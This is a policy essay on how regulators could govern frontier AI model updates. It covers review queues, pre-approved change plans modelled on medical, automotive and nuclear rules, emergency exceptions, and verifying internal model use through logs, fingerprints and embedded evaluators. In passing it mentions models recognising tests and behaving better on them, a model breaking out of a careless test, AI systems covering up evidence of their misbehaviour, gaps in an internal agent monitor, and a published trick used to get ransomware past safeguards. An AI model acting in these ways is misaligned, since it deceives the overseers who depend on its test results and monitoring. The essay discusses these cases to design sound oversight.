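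The formula assumes that Larkfield knows *F* and τ before it starts, and that it repairs whatever it finds. In practice, Larkfield would have to estimate τ from the tests. If testers find eight serious faults in the first week, four in the second and two in the third, the weekly count is halving, which implies a τ of about 10 days and perhaps two faults still to find. If they then find six in the fourth week, the estimate was wrong and Larkfield should not release the model on schedule. Developers could publish these weekly counts without describing the faults, which would give regulators some evidence for choosing between 14 days and 90.

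## Whether reviewers can keep up with frequent changes

A 30-day review takes longer than 30 days if no reviewer is free to start it, because the model must wait in a queue. Such queues grow much faster than the workload that causes them.

Suppose one team reviews models one at a time, models arrive at random, and reviews last 30 days on average but vary a great deal. If ρ (rho) is the share of time the team is busy, the average wait before a review begins is

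ρ/(1 − ρ) × the average length of a review

Working without a break, this team could finish about 12 reviews a year.

| Share of time busy | Models received per year | Average wait for a review to begin | Wait plus review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.1 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 80% | 9.7 | 120 days | 150 days |
| 90% | 11.0 | 270 days | 300 days |
| 95% | 11.6 | 570 days | 600 days |

About one extra model a year is enough to take the team from 80% busy to 90%, and it adds five months to the average wait. Idle time keeps the queue short, though a budget office might see a team that is idle a fifth of the time as too large. If models arrive faster than the team can review them, the queue keeps growing. Anthropic's eleven launches between April and November 2026 amount to about 17 a year, so this team could not have kept up with Anthropic alone if every launch had needed a full review.

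These are long-run averages, and a new team with no backlog would take years to build queues this long. The formula also assumes review times vary widely, with a standard deviation equal to the average. If every review took exactly 30 days, the waits would be half as long. But wide variation seems realistic. British government testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, while METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks.

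If a team has a 120-day queue, adding a second team that shares the same list would cut the wait to about 6 days. Halving the length of each review would cut it to 10 days, and halving the number of models that need review would cut it to 20. A second team helps this much only if either team can review any model, which is doubtful when one specializes in biology and the other in hacking.

### Staff and completed tests

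The US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or between one and two a month since it began work in early 2024, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. How many of these were full reviews is unclear, because an evaluation may cover a single danger. The centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also has to assess systems from foreign adversaries, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

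Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. By its review of 2025, it had tested more than 30 models in about two years. ABC News puts the American budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding estimates probably differ because Transformer includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan in this year's American funding.

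The British institute can also work quickly. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, although testing may have started earlier. But its access depends on developers and, in practice, on the American government. In October 2026, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, a minister said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

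Counts of the EU AI Office's staff depend on which units they include. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office has more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. These posts are probably the 38 new staff mentioned in WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), which describes the expansion as already under way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising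 general-purpose models by 2030.

The European office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it has little record to judge. Forkast reports that it has sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, which is much less work than reviewing 30 models. But its task is lighter than a testing body's, because developers do the assessments and send in reports. The Future Society's count of updates that could raise systemic risk comes to about 65 a year for five companies. If each led to a revised report, 40 people working 220 days a year could spend 135 person-days on each if they did nothing else, or 27 if they gave the reports a fifth of their time. Twenty-seven person-days is enough to read a report closely and question the company about it, but probably not to repeat its tests.

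More money would help reviewers keep up, though perhaps slowly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that it is hard to recruit people who could easily earn more at a company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill under discussion would give the American centre $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain plans to put another £120 million into its institute. Some of that may have to go on computing power. The institute has warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute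 warns* (2026).

At these staffing levels, no government could closely review every update from every frontier developer. Regulators of medical devices, cars and nuclear plants have the same problem, and all let manufacturers or operators make many changes without asking first.

### Medical devices

The maker of a medical device that uses AI can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives advice on writing these plans.

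According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a company that sells software for finding lung tumours in scans might use the description to list the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on newer scans and accepting images from a second brand of scanner.

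The protocol describes how the company will gather data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. It also fixes the passing scores before anyone has seen a result. For example, the software might have to find at least 90% of the tumours in scans not used in training, and raise false alarms for no more than 15% of healthy patients. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of making both together.

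The company can release a retrained version that finds 92% of the tumours and meets the other requirements, but not one that finds 88%. If the company wants the software to start predicting how fast a tumour will grow, it has to apply again, because the FDA never agreed to that use.

A real example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). No patient's data could be used for both training and testing. The maker also checked whether the new version was meaningfully worse than the previous one for any of several separate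 groups of patients.

The fixed overall targets stop small declines in overall performance from adding up. But results for each patient group are compared with those of the previous version, so performance for one group could decline slightly with each update while the overall score stayed on target.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had one of these plans. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. All of these devices were authorised before the August 2025 guidance, so plans may be more common now. The count also doesn't show how many makers later updated a device under their plan, which would be better evidence that the system works.

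Over half the plans were in radiology, probably because software that reads scans does one task and doctors can usually establish the right answer. A frontier model has millions of uses, many without a right answer, and its developer learns of some of them only from customers. The FDA's method could work quite well for a product that uses a frontier model for one narrow purpose, such as sorting hospital referrals, but it would work badly for the general model, because passing scores can cover only the uses and failures that somebody listed.

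### Cars

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates to vehicles in countries that apply it. Before a car can go on sale there, an authority must approve its type by confirming that the design meets the rules on brakes, steering, lights and so on. Regulation 156 also requires the authority to examine the manufacturer's system for managing updates. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

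To get the certificate, the manufacturer must show that it can identify which cars an update is for, confirm that the update is compatible with what is already on them, and record what it changes. The cars must also be protected against fake updates. If an update sent over the air fails halfway, the car must be able to return to its previous software or go into a safe state.

According to itemis, a software company, the manufacturer must also assess whether each update affects an existing type approval or requires an extension. A new radio menu would normally not affect the approval. Software that changed how the car steers could take the car outside what the authority approved, and the manufacturer would then have to apply for an extension before releasing the update. An identification number records the approved software configuration for each regulation, such as the one on steering. GlobalAutoRegs'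 *UN R156* lists a working paper on how these numbers should work when one update affects several approvals.

Certifying the update process would suit AI products that change too often for anyone to review each version, like Cursor's Composer. The identification number would also be easy to adopt. If Larkfield gave each reviewed combination of weights, system instructions, tools and filters its own number, customers could tell when any of them had changed. Wang's proposed hash would reveal only changes to the weights.

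The weakness is that it is hard to decide when an update needs a new approval. A carmaker can test new steering software on a track against a written standard. There is no comparable standard for whether a model gives honest advice, so a certified developer might follow its process perfectly and still release a harmful update, like the one OpenAI released for GPT-4o.

### Nuclear plants

Operators of American nuclear plants constantly replace equipment and rewrite procedures. They must use the test in Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear rules to decide which changes need permission. NRC (1997), a staff paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls this test "a regulatory threshold".

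The operator starts with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents that could happen there. The operator screens out changes that do not affect anything the report relies on. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, allows any other change without a licence amendment if the change does not alter the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of a list of criteria.

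The criteria mostly concern the accidents and equipment failures in the report. A change needs approval if it would make one of them more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse. It also needs approval if it could cause a type of accident not in the report, or make important equipment fail with a different result.

Suppose a plant has two separate analogue controllers, so that one can take over if the other fails. The operator wants to replace them with digital controllers that run the same software. Each new controller may be more reliable than the old one, but a single software error could disable both at once. If the safety report doesn't cover that kind of failure, the operator needs approval even if the average failure rate has gone down.

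The word "minimal" dates from NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). Under the earlier wording, any possible increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident required approval. The 1997 staff paper had also described areas where the industry's practice differed from what the regulator's staff expected, which is a predictable result of letting operators classify their own changes. NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives inspectors guidance on which changes need a written evaluation. Operators must keep these evaluations and send the regulator summaries at least every two years. The commission has been revising the wider set of rules that includes section 50.59, so some details may change.

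Of the ideas in the three systems, the criterion about new types of accident is the best suited to AI, because it does not depend on an average score. But it works for reactors because engineers have spent decades listing what can go wrong, whereas an AI developer's safety case might cover a dozen dangers. If Larkfield applied the criterion strictly, every update would go to review, because almost any round of training could cause a failure that the safety case had not considered. A loose reading would only require Larkfield to say that it couldn't think of a new failure, and new failures can be hard to foresee. Before Betley's experiment, few people would have listed "wants to enslave humanity" as a possible result of training on insecure code.

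### A change plan for a frontier model

A pre-approved plan for a frontier model could combine parts of all three systems. It would start from a model that has passed a full review and record the exact weights, instructions, tools and filters.

The plan would then list the permitted changes. Larkfield might be allowed to tighten its filters, reword its system instructions and train the model further with the kinds of data and reward signals the reviewers had already examined. Total effective compute could not exceed 1.5 times that of the reviewed model. A new tool, form of memory, reward signal or base model would need a full review, and so would any change that could plausibly cause a type of failure missing from the safety case.

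Each permitted update would still have to pass tests with passing scores set in advance. Larkfield would compare the new version with the reviewed one on standard and fresh prompts, and scores on dangerous abilities could not rise by more than a stated margin. It would then release the update in stages. The plan would expire after six months.

Under this plan, eight of the twelve updates in Larkfield's calendar could go ahead without a full review.

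| Update | What the plan requires |
|---|---|
| New system instructions (January, November) | Tests only |
| Tighter filters (March, June) | Tests only |
| Further training (February, May, September, October) | Tests only |
| Further training (December) | Full review, because three rounds of 1.2 times make 1.73 |
| Browsing tool (April) and memory on by default (August) | Full review |
| New base model (July) | Full review |

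If one team had to review every update from two companies like Larkfield, it would receive 24 updates a year and could finish reviewing about 12. With the plan, it would receive eight. If these arrived at random, the average wait would be about 58 days, and adding a second team would cut that to less than four days. The reviewers would also need time to examine the plans themselves, especially the first ones.

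### Where the plan would break down

A list of permitted changes can catch some updates that tests miss. For example, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o added a new reward signal based on users' ratings. A plan that allowed only familiar reward signals would have required review of that update, even if no one had thought to test for flattery.

The list would offer less protection against harmful effects from ordinary data. Larkfield's plan might well permit training on farming material like that in Bakman and colleagues' experiment, and its fresh prompts would reveal the resulting discrimination only if some of them involved job applicants. Reviewers could remove almost everything unfamiliar from the list, but then most updates would need a full review and the queue would return.

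Fixed tests are also less reliable for a frontier model than for tumour-detection software, because a frontier model may recognise a test and behave better on it. The developer may also have known the passing scores for months and trained the model to reach them. Reviewers could keep some test prompts secret and replace them often, though this would make results harder to compare from one update to the next.

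If someone published a reliable way around Larkfield's filters, the plan would have to lapse, or at least stop covering new releases. Otherwise every later version might pass because it was no worse than a model that no longer met the standard.

Larkfield would also be judging its own updates, as nuclear operators do, but an outside auditor could check a sample. If Larkfield made 40 updates under the plan and wrongly classified four, an auditor who examined ten at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the errors. That risk is a reasonable deterrent if the penalty is losing the plan, because Larkfield would then have to submit every update for review.

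Change plans depend on a first approval that a regulator has the power to refuse. The FDA can keep a device off the market, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can deny a licence. Frontier models need no such approval in the United States or the EU, so a change plan for one is only the company's promise to follow its own procedure.

Regulators could begin with safety filters, which do a narrow enough job to be tested much like medical devices. A plan for filters would cover only two of Larkfield's twelve updates, but reviewers could use it to check, with little effort, whether companies classify their own changes honestly before anyone relied on such a plan for the model itself.

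## Emergency exceptions

Some repairs are unplanned and cannot wait for a review or a release date. If the rule does not allow them, a developer must either break the rule or leave people exposed to preventable harm.

If someone published a way round Larkfield's safeguards and criminals started using it to write ransomware, Larkfield would need to tighten its filters that day. If a routine update left its coding agent deleting customers' files, Larkfield would want to restore the old version. A harder case is an attack that spreads through hospital networks by exploiting a flaw that Larkfield's unreleased model can find but its current model cannot. The remedy would be to use the more capable model sooner, which the limit exists to prevent.

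Ordinary software already has a waiting period with a built-in exception. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the outside packages a program relies on, now waits at least three days after a routine release, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026). In September 2025, an attacker added malware to packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads. People caught the bad versions in about two hours, but an automatic tool could have proposed them in that time.

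Fixes for known security flaws are exempt from the three-day wait. The exemption requires a published advisory, so an author cannot skip the wait just by calling a release urgent. Frontier AI has no comparable public list of faults, so someone has to judge each claim of urgency.

### Which responses need consent

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of responses to models that prove dangerous after release, including emergency shutdown. The best way to decide which responses should need permission is to ask how much untested behaviour each one adds.

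A developer should never need consent to switch a model off, because doing so puts no unreviewed changes into use. A developer that can restore a model within an hour can reverse a needless shutdown, but it may not be able to reverse the harm from a late one. Shutdown still hurts people who depend on the model, so the developer should switch off only one tool or one group of accounts where that is enough.

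Rollback adds little new risk if the old version passed a review. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers a recent example, the emergency order for the A320 family after a jet pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. Most of the affected jets needed only an earlier version of their flight-control software. Larkfield should also be free to restore an earlier version, provided it still meets the standard it passed. If attackers have since learned to defeat that version's safeguards, rollback would create a new emergency.

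Tighter filters should be exempt from review but not from testing. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 was a rapid update to threat detection, and the company did not release it in stages. A guide from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recommends staged release. Staged release can be quick. If Larkfield sends 1% of its 10 million daily conversations through a new filter, it will see about 700 in ten minutes, enough to notice if the filter is blocking everything.

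Further training should require consent, because even a narrow round of training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and a hurried round gets the least testing. It is also rarely the only option, since Larkfield can usually restore the old version or block the dangerous requests while the retrained model goes through its normal review. The exception should apply when the fault is present in every version Larkfield can still run and filters do not contain it.

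Using a more capable model needs the most scrutiny, since it introduces abilities that nobody has finished reviewing when the staff are already busy. A strict ban would still be a mistake, because in the earlier calculation the best wait was zero when delay was harmful enough, and delay during a spreading attack on hospitals might be that harmful.

Larkfield could give a few defenders access to the model without releasing it to the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for security work, and *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* suggests building a standard release process on it. Before anyone agrees to such access, they should test the claim that only the new model can solve the problem by giving the same problem to the new model and an older one, with enough computing power for the older one to make the test fair.

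### Wang's emergency clause

Wang's proposed wait would delay even a repair to the weights of a covered model. Her emergency clause therefore lets the auditor authorise early use of one named checkpoint, only to respond to a specific incident. In her example, a model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. A standards body or legislature then confirms or revokes the auditor's decision within a number of days that she leaves blank.

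The auditor already holds the checkpoint's hash, so the permission can lapse as soon as Larkfield trains that checkpoint any further. This is a simple and effective way to stop Larkfield from using one emergency to justify a series of new models. It also makes sense to divide the decision between an auditor, who can respond at night, and a public body, which can later overrule an auditor who approved too readily.

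The clause does not specify what happens if the public body fails to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar gap in a proposed system of federal testing, under which a developer could release its model if government testers missed their deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the testers' capacity. In an emergency, the permission should end if the public body does not answer.

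A later revocation also cannot undo what people did with the model in the meantime, so the auditor should restrict access from the start. An agency with an official on call would be a better choice for the second decision than a legislature, which may not be in session.

### Emergency rules in other fields

Section 50.54(x) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lets the licence holder of an American nuclear plant depart from its licence without the regulator's prior approval when it must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within the licence. A licensed senior operator must approve the action, and the licence holder must tell the regulator within an hour.

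Even a short exception can be hard to apply. NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* (1982) presented the original proposal as a clarification of what operators could already do. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) proposed to clarify the requirements again. An exception for AI companies should be clear enough that an engineer on the night shift can tell, without a lawyer, whether restoring last week's model is legal.

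When obeying a licence condition would force a shutdown with no benefit to safety, an operator that wants an exception must ask the NRC not to enforce the condition. The regulations also contain an exception for national security emergencies. According to the eCFR, an act of Congress or an official order must establish the emergency, so the operator cannot declare one itself.

In aviation emergencies, the regulator acts, usually by restricting what others do. According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, an emergency directive binds each aircraft owner who actually receives it, and the agency must then publish an identical rule to bind everyone else. The FAA (2025) sent one on 8 November 2025 after an engine and its mounting tore off an MD-11 during take-off. It grounded MD-11s until their owners had inspected and, where necessary, repaired them. The published rule took effect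 on 1 December, and the public could comment until 29 December, 51 days after the order.

IT departments use emergency changes for live incidents and urgent security repairs. Under ITIL, widely used guidance for running IT services, a smaller group can approve the change and staff can finish some of the paperwork later. They should still test the change as far as time allows.

| | Nuclear plant | Aircraft | IT department | Wang's rule |
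|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Licensed senior operator | Regulator | Manager or small emergency board | Auditor, then a public body |
| Evidence needed | Immediate danger and no adequate lawful alternative in sight | Unsafe condition that needs immediate action | Live incident or urgent flaw | A specific incident, with no standard of proof |
| Scope | Reasonable action to protect the public | Named aircraft models | The repair | One checkpoint for one incident |
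| Expiry | No fixed date | No fixed date | No fixed date | When the public body revokes it |
| Afterwards | Report within an hour | Published rule and public comments | Records and review | Confirmation or revocation |

All four are weakest on expiry. This matters less for a nuclear operator, who may need to depart from the licence for only a few minutes, or for an aircraft repair that is meant to be permanent. But Larkfield would benefit from its new model every extra day the permission lasted, so an AI rule needs an expiry date.

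The FDA's emergency use authorisation is a closer comparison than the three older systems, none of which is mainly a way to introduce a new product. It lets doctors use an unapproved medicine in a declared emergency if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. The agency authorised hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation in June, after deciding that the drug was unlikely to work. The power to revoke let the agency correct its mistake, but patients had by then taken the drug for weeks. A regulator that temporarily authorises a powerful AI model in an emergency should expect to make similar mistakes.

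### How developers could abuse the exception

A company could describe a release as urgent because a competitor has launched a similar model. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. This has some logic because one company's restraint may not reduce the danger much when a similar model is already available. But the second release would not help anyone harmed by the first, and if launches counted as emergencies, each company's emergency release would trigger the next.

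Bundling unreviewed upgrades with an urgent repair is harder to prevent. Suppose reviewers approved Larkfield's model in July and the company has since trained it for three further rounds. If Larkfield applies the repair to its newest checkpoint, customers also receive the gains from all three rounds, which nobody has reviewed. The remedy is to require developers to apply repairs to the version already in use. Larkfield will rightly object that this means doing the work twice, but the extra work is a modest burden and keeps upgrades out of emergency releases.

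A developer might also create the urgency by waiting, a problem American nuclear regulators have faced. Under guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff may choose not to enforce a licence condition only if the operator has not abused a separate emergency procedure by applying too late for a licence change. Staff should use this discretion infrequently and are never obliged to use it. Refusing a late request works tolerably well when the operator bears the loss from a shutdown. It would work badly for AI if refusing a repair harmed other people, so it would be better to allow the repair and penalise the delay afterwards.

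The NRC's guidance shows that the regulator anticipated abuse, but not how often operators tried it. Federal rulemaking provides better evidence of heavy use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *May FAA change its regulations without first issuing an ANPRM or NPRM?* lets the FAA skip prior public comment for "good cause", but requires it to publish its finding and reasons. Other agencies have the same exception. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that from 2003 to 2010 they issued about 35% of major rules without first publishing a proposal, most often citing good cause. An exception can therefore become routine, although the figure doesn't show how many of the claims were unjustified, because Congress had set short deadlines for some of these rules.

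Precise definitions of an emergency would help limit disputes. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, four years after Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, nobody had settled which incidents count. The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* states that there is too little time for comments before issuing a directive if owners must complete the remedy in less than 60 days. A company can argue about the date, but it has much less room to do so than to argue about whether something is "critical".

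Governments can misuse emergency powers too, or fail to use them. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the proposed FRONTIER Act would create an emergency shutdown power but leave enforcement to a single under secretary of commerce. If that official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could. Aviation law partly addresses this problem by giving emergency powers to several officials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency orders*, several senior FAA lawyers can issue an emergency order against an "imminent hazard", and the official who issued it may lift it once the hazard has passed.

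### A model clause

A short clause could combine the better parts of these rules:

1. The developer may at any time switch off a model or feature, restore a version that has passed review and still meets the standard, or tighten a safety filter. It must preserve the evidence and tell the auditor within 24 hours.
2. The auditor may allow early use of one identified version. The developer must show that serious harm is happening or likely within seven days, that the steps in paragraph 1 will not stop it, and that this version will help.
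3. A repair must start from the version already in use. If the developer needs a substantially more capable model instead, the public agency must also consent, and only named people may use the model, for this incident alone.
4. Permission ends after seven days unless the agency confirms it, and after 30 days in any case.
5. Lost revenue and a competitor's release are not emergencies. A developer that caused the urgency by waiting may receive permission but must pay a penalty.
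6. Within 30 days of the end, the developer must publish an account of the incident. The version must still complete its ordinary review and waiting period.

The periods are guesses, and a regulator should revise them after the first few cases. The regulator should also publish how often each developer uses paragraph 2. If a developer makes 40 updates in a year, two permissions may be bad luck, but twelve would suggest it was using the exception to avoid review.

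### Forty-eight hours at Larkfield

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, Larkfield's monitoring system flags 40 accounts using a newly published trick to obtain ransomware. A supplier of hospital software reports that attackers have locked the records of three hospitals.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, an early proposal from August 2026, recommends using the first six hours to preserve evidence, before anyone's preferred explanation becomes the official account. Larkfield copies its logs, then suspends the accounts at hour 1. It also switches off the tool that runs code for any account less than a week old. Paragraph 1 covers both steps, so nobody has to approve them.

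By hour 6 the staff have a tighter filter that blocks 97% of the recorded attack requests but also 2% of legitimate security questions. They test it on 1% of conversations for half an hour, see no worse side effects, and extend it to everyone by hour 8. They tell the auditor what they have done.

The ransomware continues to spread because the attackers already have a working copy. At hour 10, the supplier admits it can't find the flaw they are exploiting. Larkfield's next model might find it, but that model is on day 20 of a 60-day wait.

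The auditor asks for a comparison, so engineers give both models old code containing five flaws that the supplier has since repaired. The current model finds one, even with ten times its usual computing power, and the new model finds four. Five flaws make a small sample, but there is no time to assemble a larger one. The auditor consents at hour 16 and the agency's duty officer at hour 18. They permit six named engineers to use the checkpoint, identified by its hash, on isolated machines.

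At hour 19, Larkfield's head of sales proposes offering the new model to other hospitals to protect them. The auditor refuses because the hospitals need the repair, not the model that finds it. The engineers locate the flaw at hour 27. The supplier's staff check the result and write a repair, which hospitals begin installing at hour 36. Larkfield gives up its access at hour 48, five days before its permission was due to expire. The new model's waiting period has 38 days left.

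Getting consent took eight hours. If the number of infected hospitals doubled every four hours, it would have quadrupled in that time. A nuclear operator would not have had to wait for consent, but a model good enough to find the flaw may also be good enough to break out of a careless test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Larkfield could have saved most of the eight hours by comparing the two models when the wait began, before the emergency.

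The later account shows that a customer reported an earlier form of the trick three weeks before the attack and that nobody followed up. Larkfield pays a penalty under paragraph 5.

Larkfield must also decide when to turn the code-running tool back on, and companies have published little that would help. *openai has already ended an internal pause* reports a search for frameworks that state what must be true before a company resumes after a pause. Apart from security levels for protecting weights, the usual condition was that risk had been "reduced to an acceptable level". The closest proposal in that search, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher standard for resuming than for stopping but does not define adequate protection for each capability. Larkfield could apply the idea by switching the tool off whenever more than 5% of test attacks succeed and restoring it only after the rate has stayed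 below 1% for a week. With a single 5% limit, chance variation alone could turn the tool on and off every few days.

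## Whether a limit could be verified and would survive competition

Larkfield's emergency permission covered one checkpoint, six engineers and seven days. To enforce terms like these, or an ordinary waiting period, someone outside the company has to find out which model did which work and when. Otherwise a company that follows the rule may fall behind one that breaks it without being detected.

### Fingerprints, logs and what they miss

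Under Wang's proposal, the waiting period begins when the developer files a hash of the new weights with an auditor. Filing the hash doesn't reveal the weights, because nobody can work them out from it. But the hash proves only that the weights existed by the filing date, so the developer could use the model for a month before filing.

Developers often run a compressed copy of a model, with each weight rounded to fewer digits, because it is cheaper. The copy behaves almost like the original but has a completely different hash, so Larkfield would have to register every copy, and the rule would have to ban research using any weights not on the auditor's list.

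To enforce that ban, the auditor needs a log of the company's internal jobs, with the time, team, project, number of chips and hash of the model used for each. The auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with Larkfield's total chip capacity. Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 chips and the log accounts for 97% of their time. If one copy of the new model runs on eight chips, the unlogged 3% could run 375 copies around the clock. Much of that gap will be broken or idle chips, but the auditor would have to confirm this.

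Real records can have larger gaps. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only an estimated 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. An auditor who relied on it alone would have missed the rest. Two settings could also turn the monitoring off for new agents. OpenAI built the system to catch misbehaving agents, not early use of a model, and has since expanded it. In October 2026 METR added a warning that AI systems may cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as critical security equipment.

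A company could also log a job under the old model's name when the new one did the work. *TOPLOC*, a method for checking which model produced a piece of text, could help detect this. As the model writes, the software records small fingerprints of its internal calculations. Someone else can later check them with a fraction of the original computation and tell whether the model or the prompt was altered. If Larkfield had mislabelled 1% of its jobs, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

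*TOPLOC* is meant for customers who want to know that a provider is running the model they paid for. An auditor would need access to the weights to use it, probably on Larkfield's premises, and it would not reveal jobs missing from the log. Full cryptographic proofs would require less trust but are much too slow. One system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single calculation by a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards.

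None of these methods tracks what happens to a model's answers. On day five of a wait, Larkfield's safety team might have the new model solve 10,000 programming problems as a test. If those solutions end up in the training data for the next model, the new model has helped to build its successor, even though every log entry is accurately labeled "safety test". Detecting this requires someone who knows what the work was for, which is the main reason to put evaluators inside the company.

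### How much access the evaluators have

Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the withheld information. Evaluators in lower tiers get less access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs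 Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI began with a three-week pilot in the summer, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one person. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the company had the two evaluators escorted on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

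In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI promised "deep access" and said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators' descriptions are more modest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to employee-like access, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access".

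| Evaluator | Team or period | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | One person each for three weeks | Escorted, on OpenAI's devices | Broad summary only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and records | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
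| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | No results about internal-only models |

The restriction on Transluce matters a great deal for a waiting period, which mostly concerns models that nobody outside the company can use. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can report which requests OpenAI refused. But if it noticed that researchers had started using an unreleased model too early, it might be unable to tell the public.

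Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI connected them to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

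The four announced OpenAI projects cover alignment, monitoring and the model's internal workings, and none is intended to check when researchers first used a model. METR's access at Anthropic resembles that of the company's own risk staff, so it should be enough to check the 14-day rule, but neither organisation has announced such a check.

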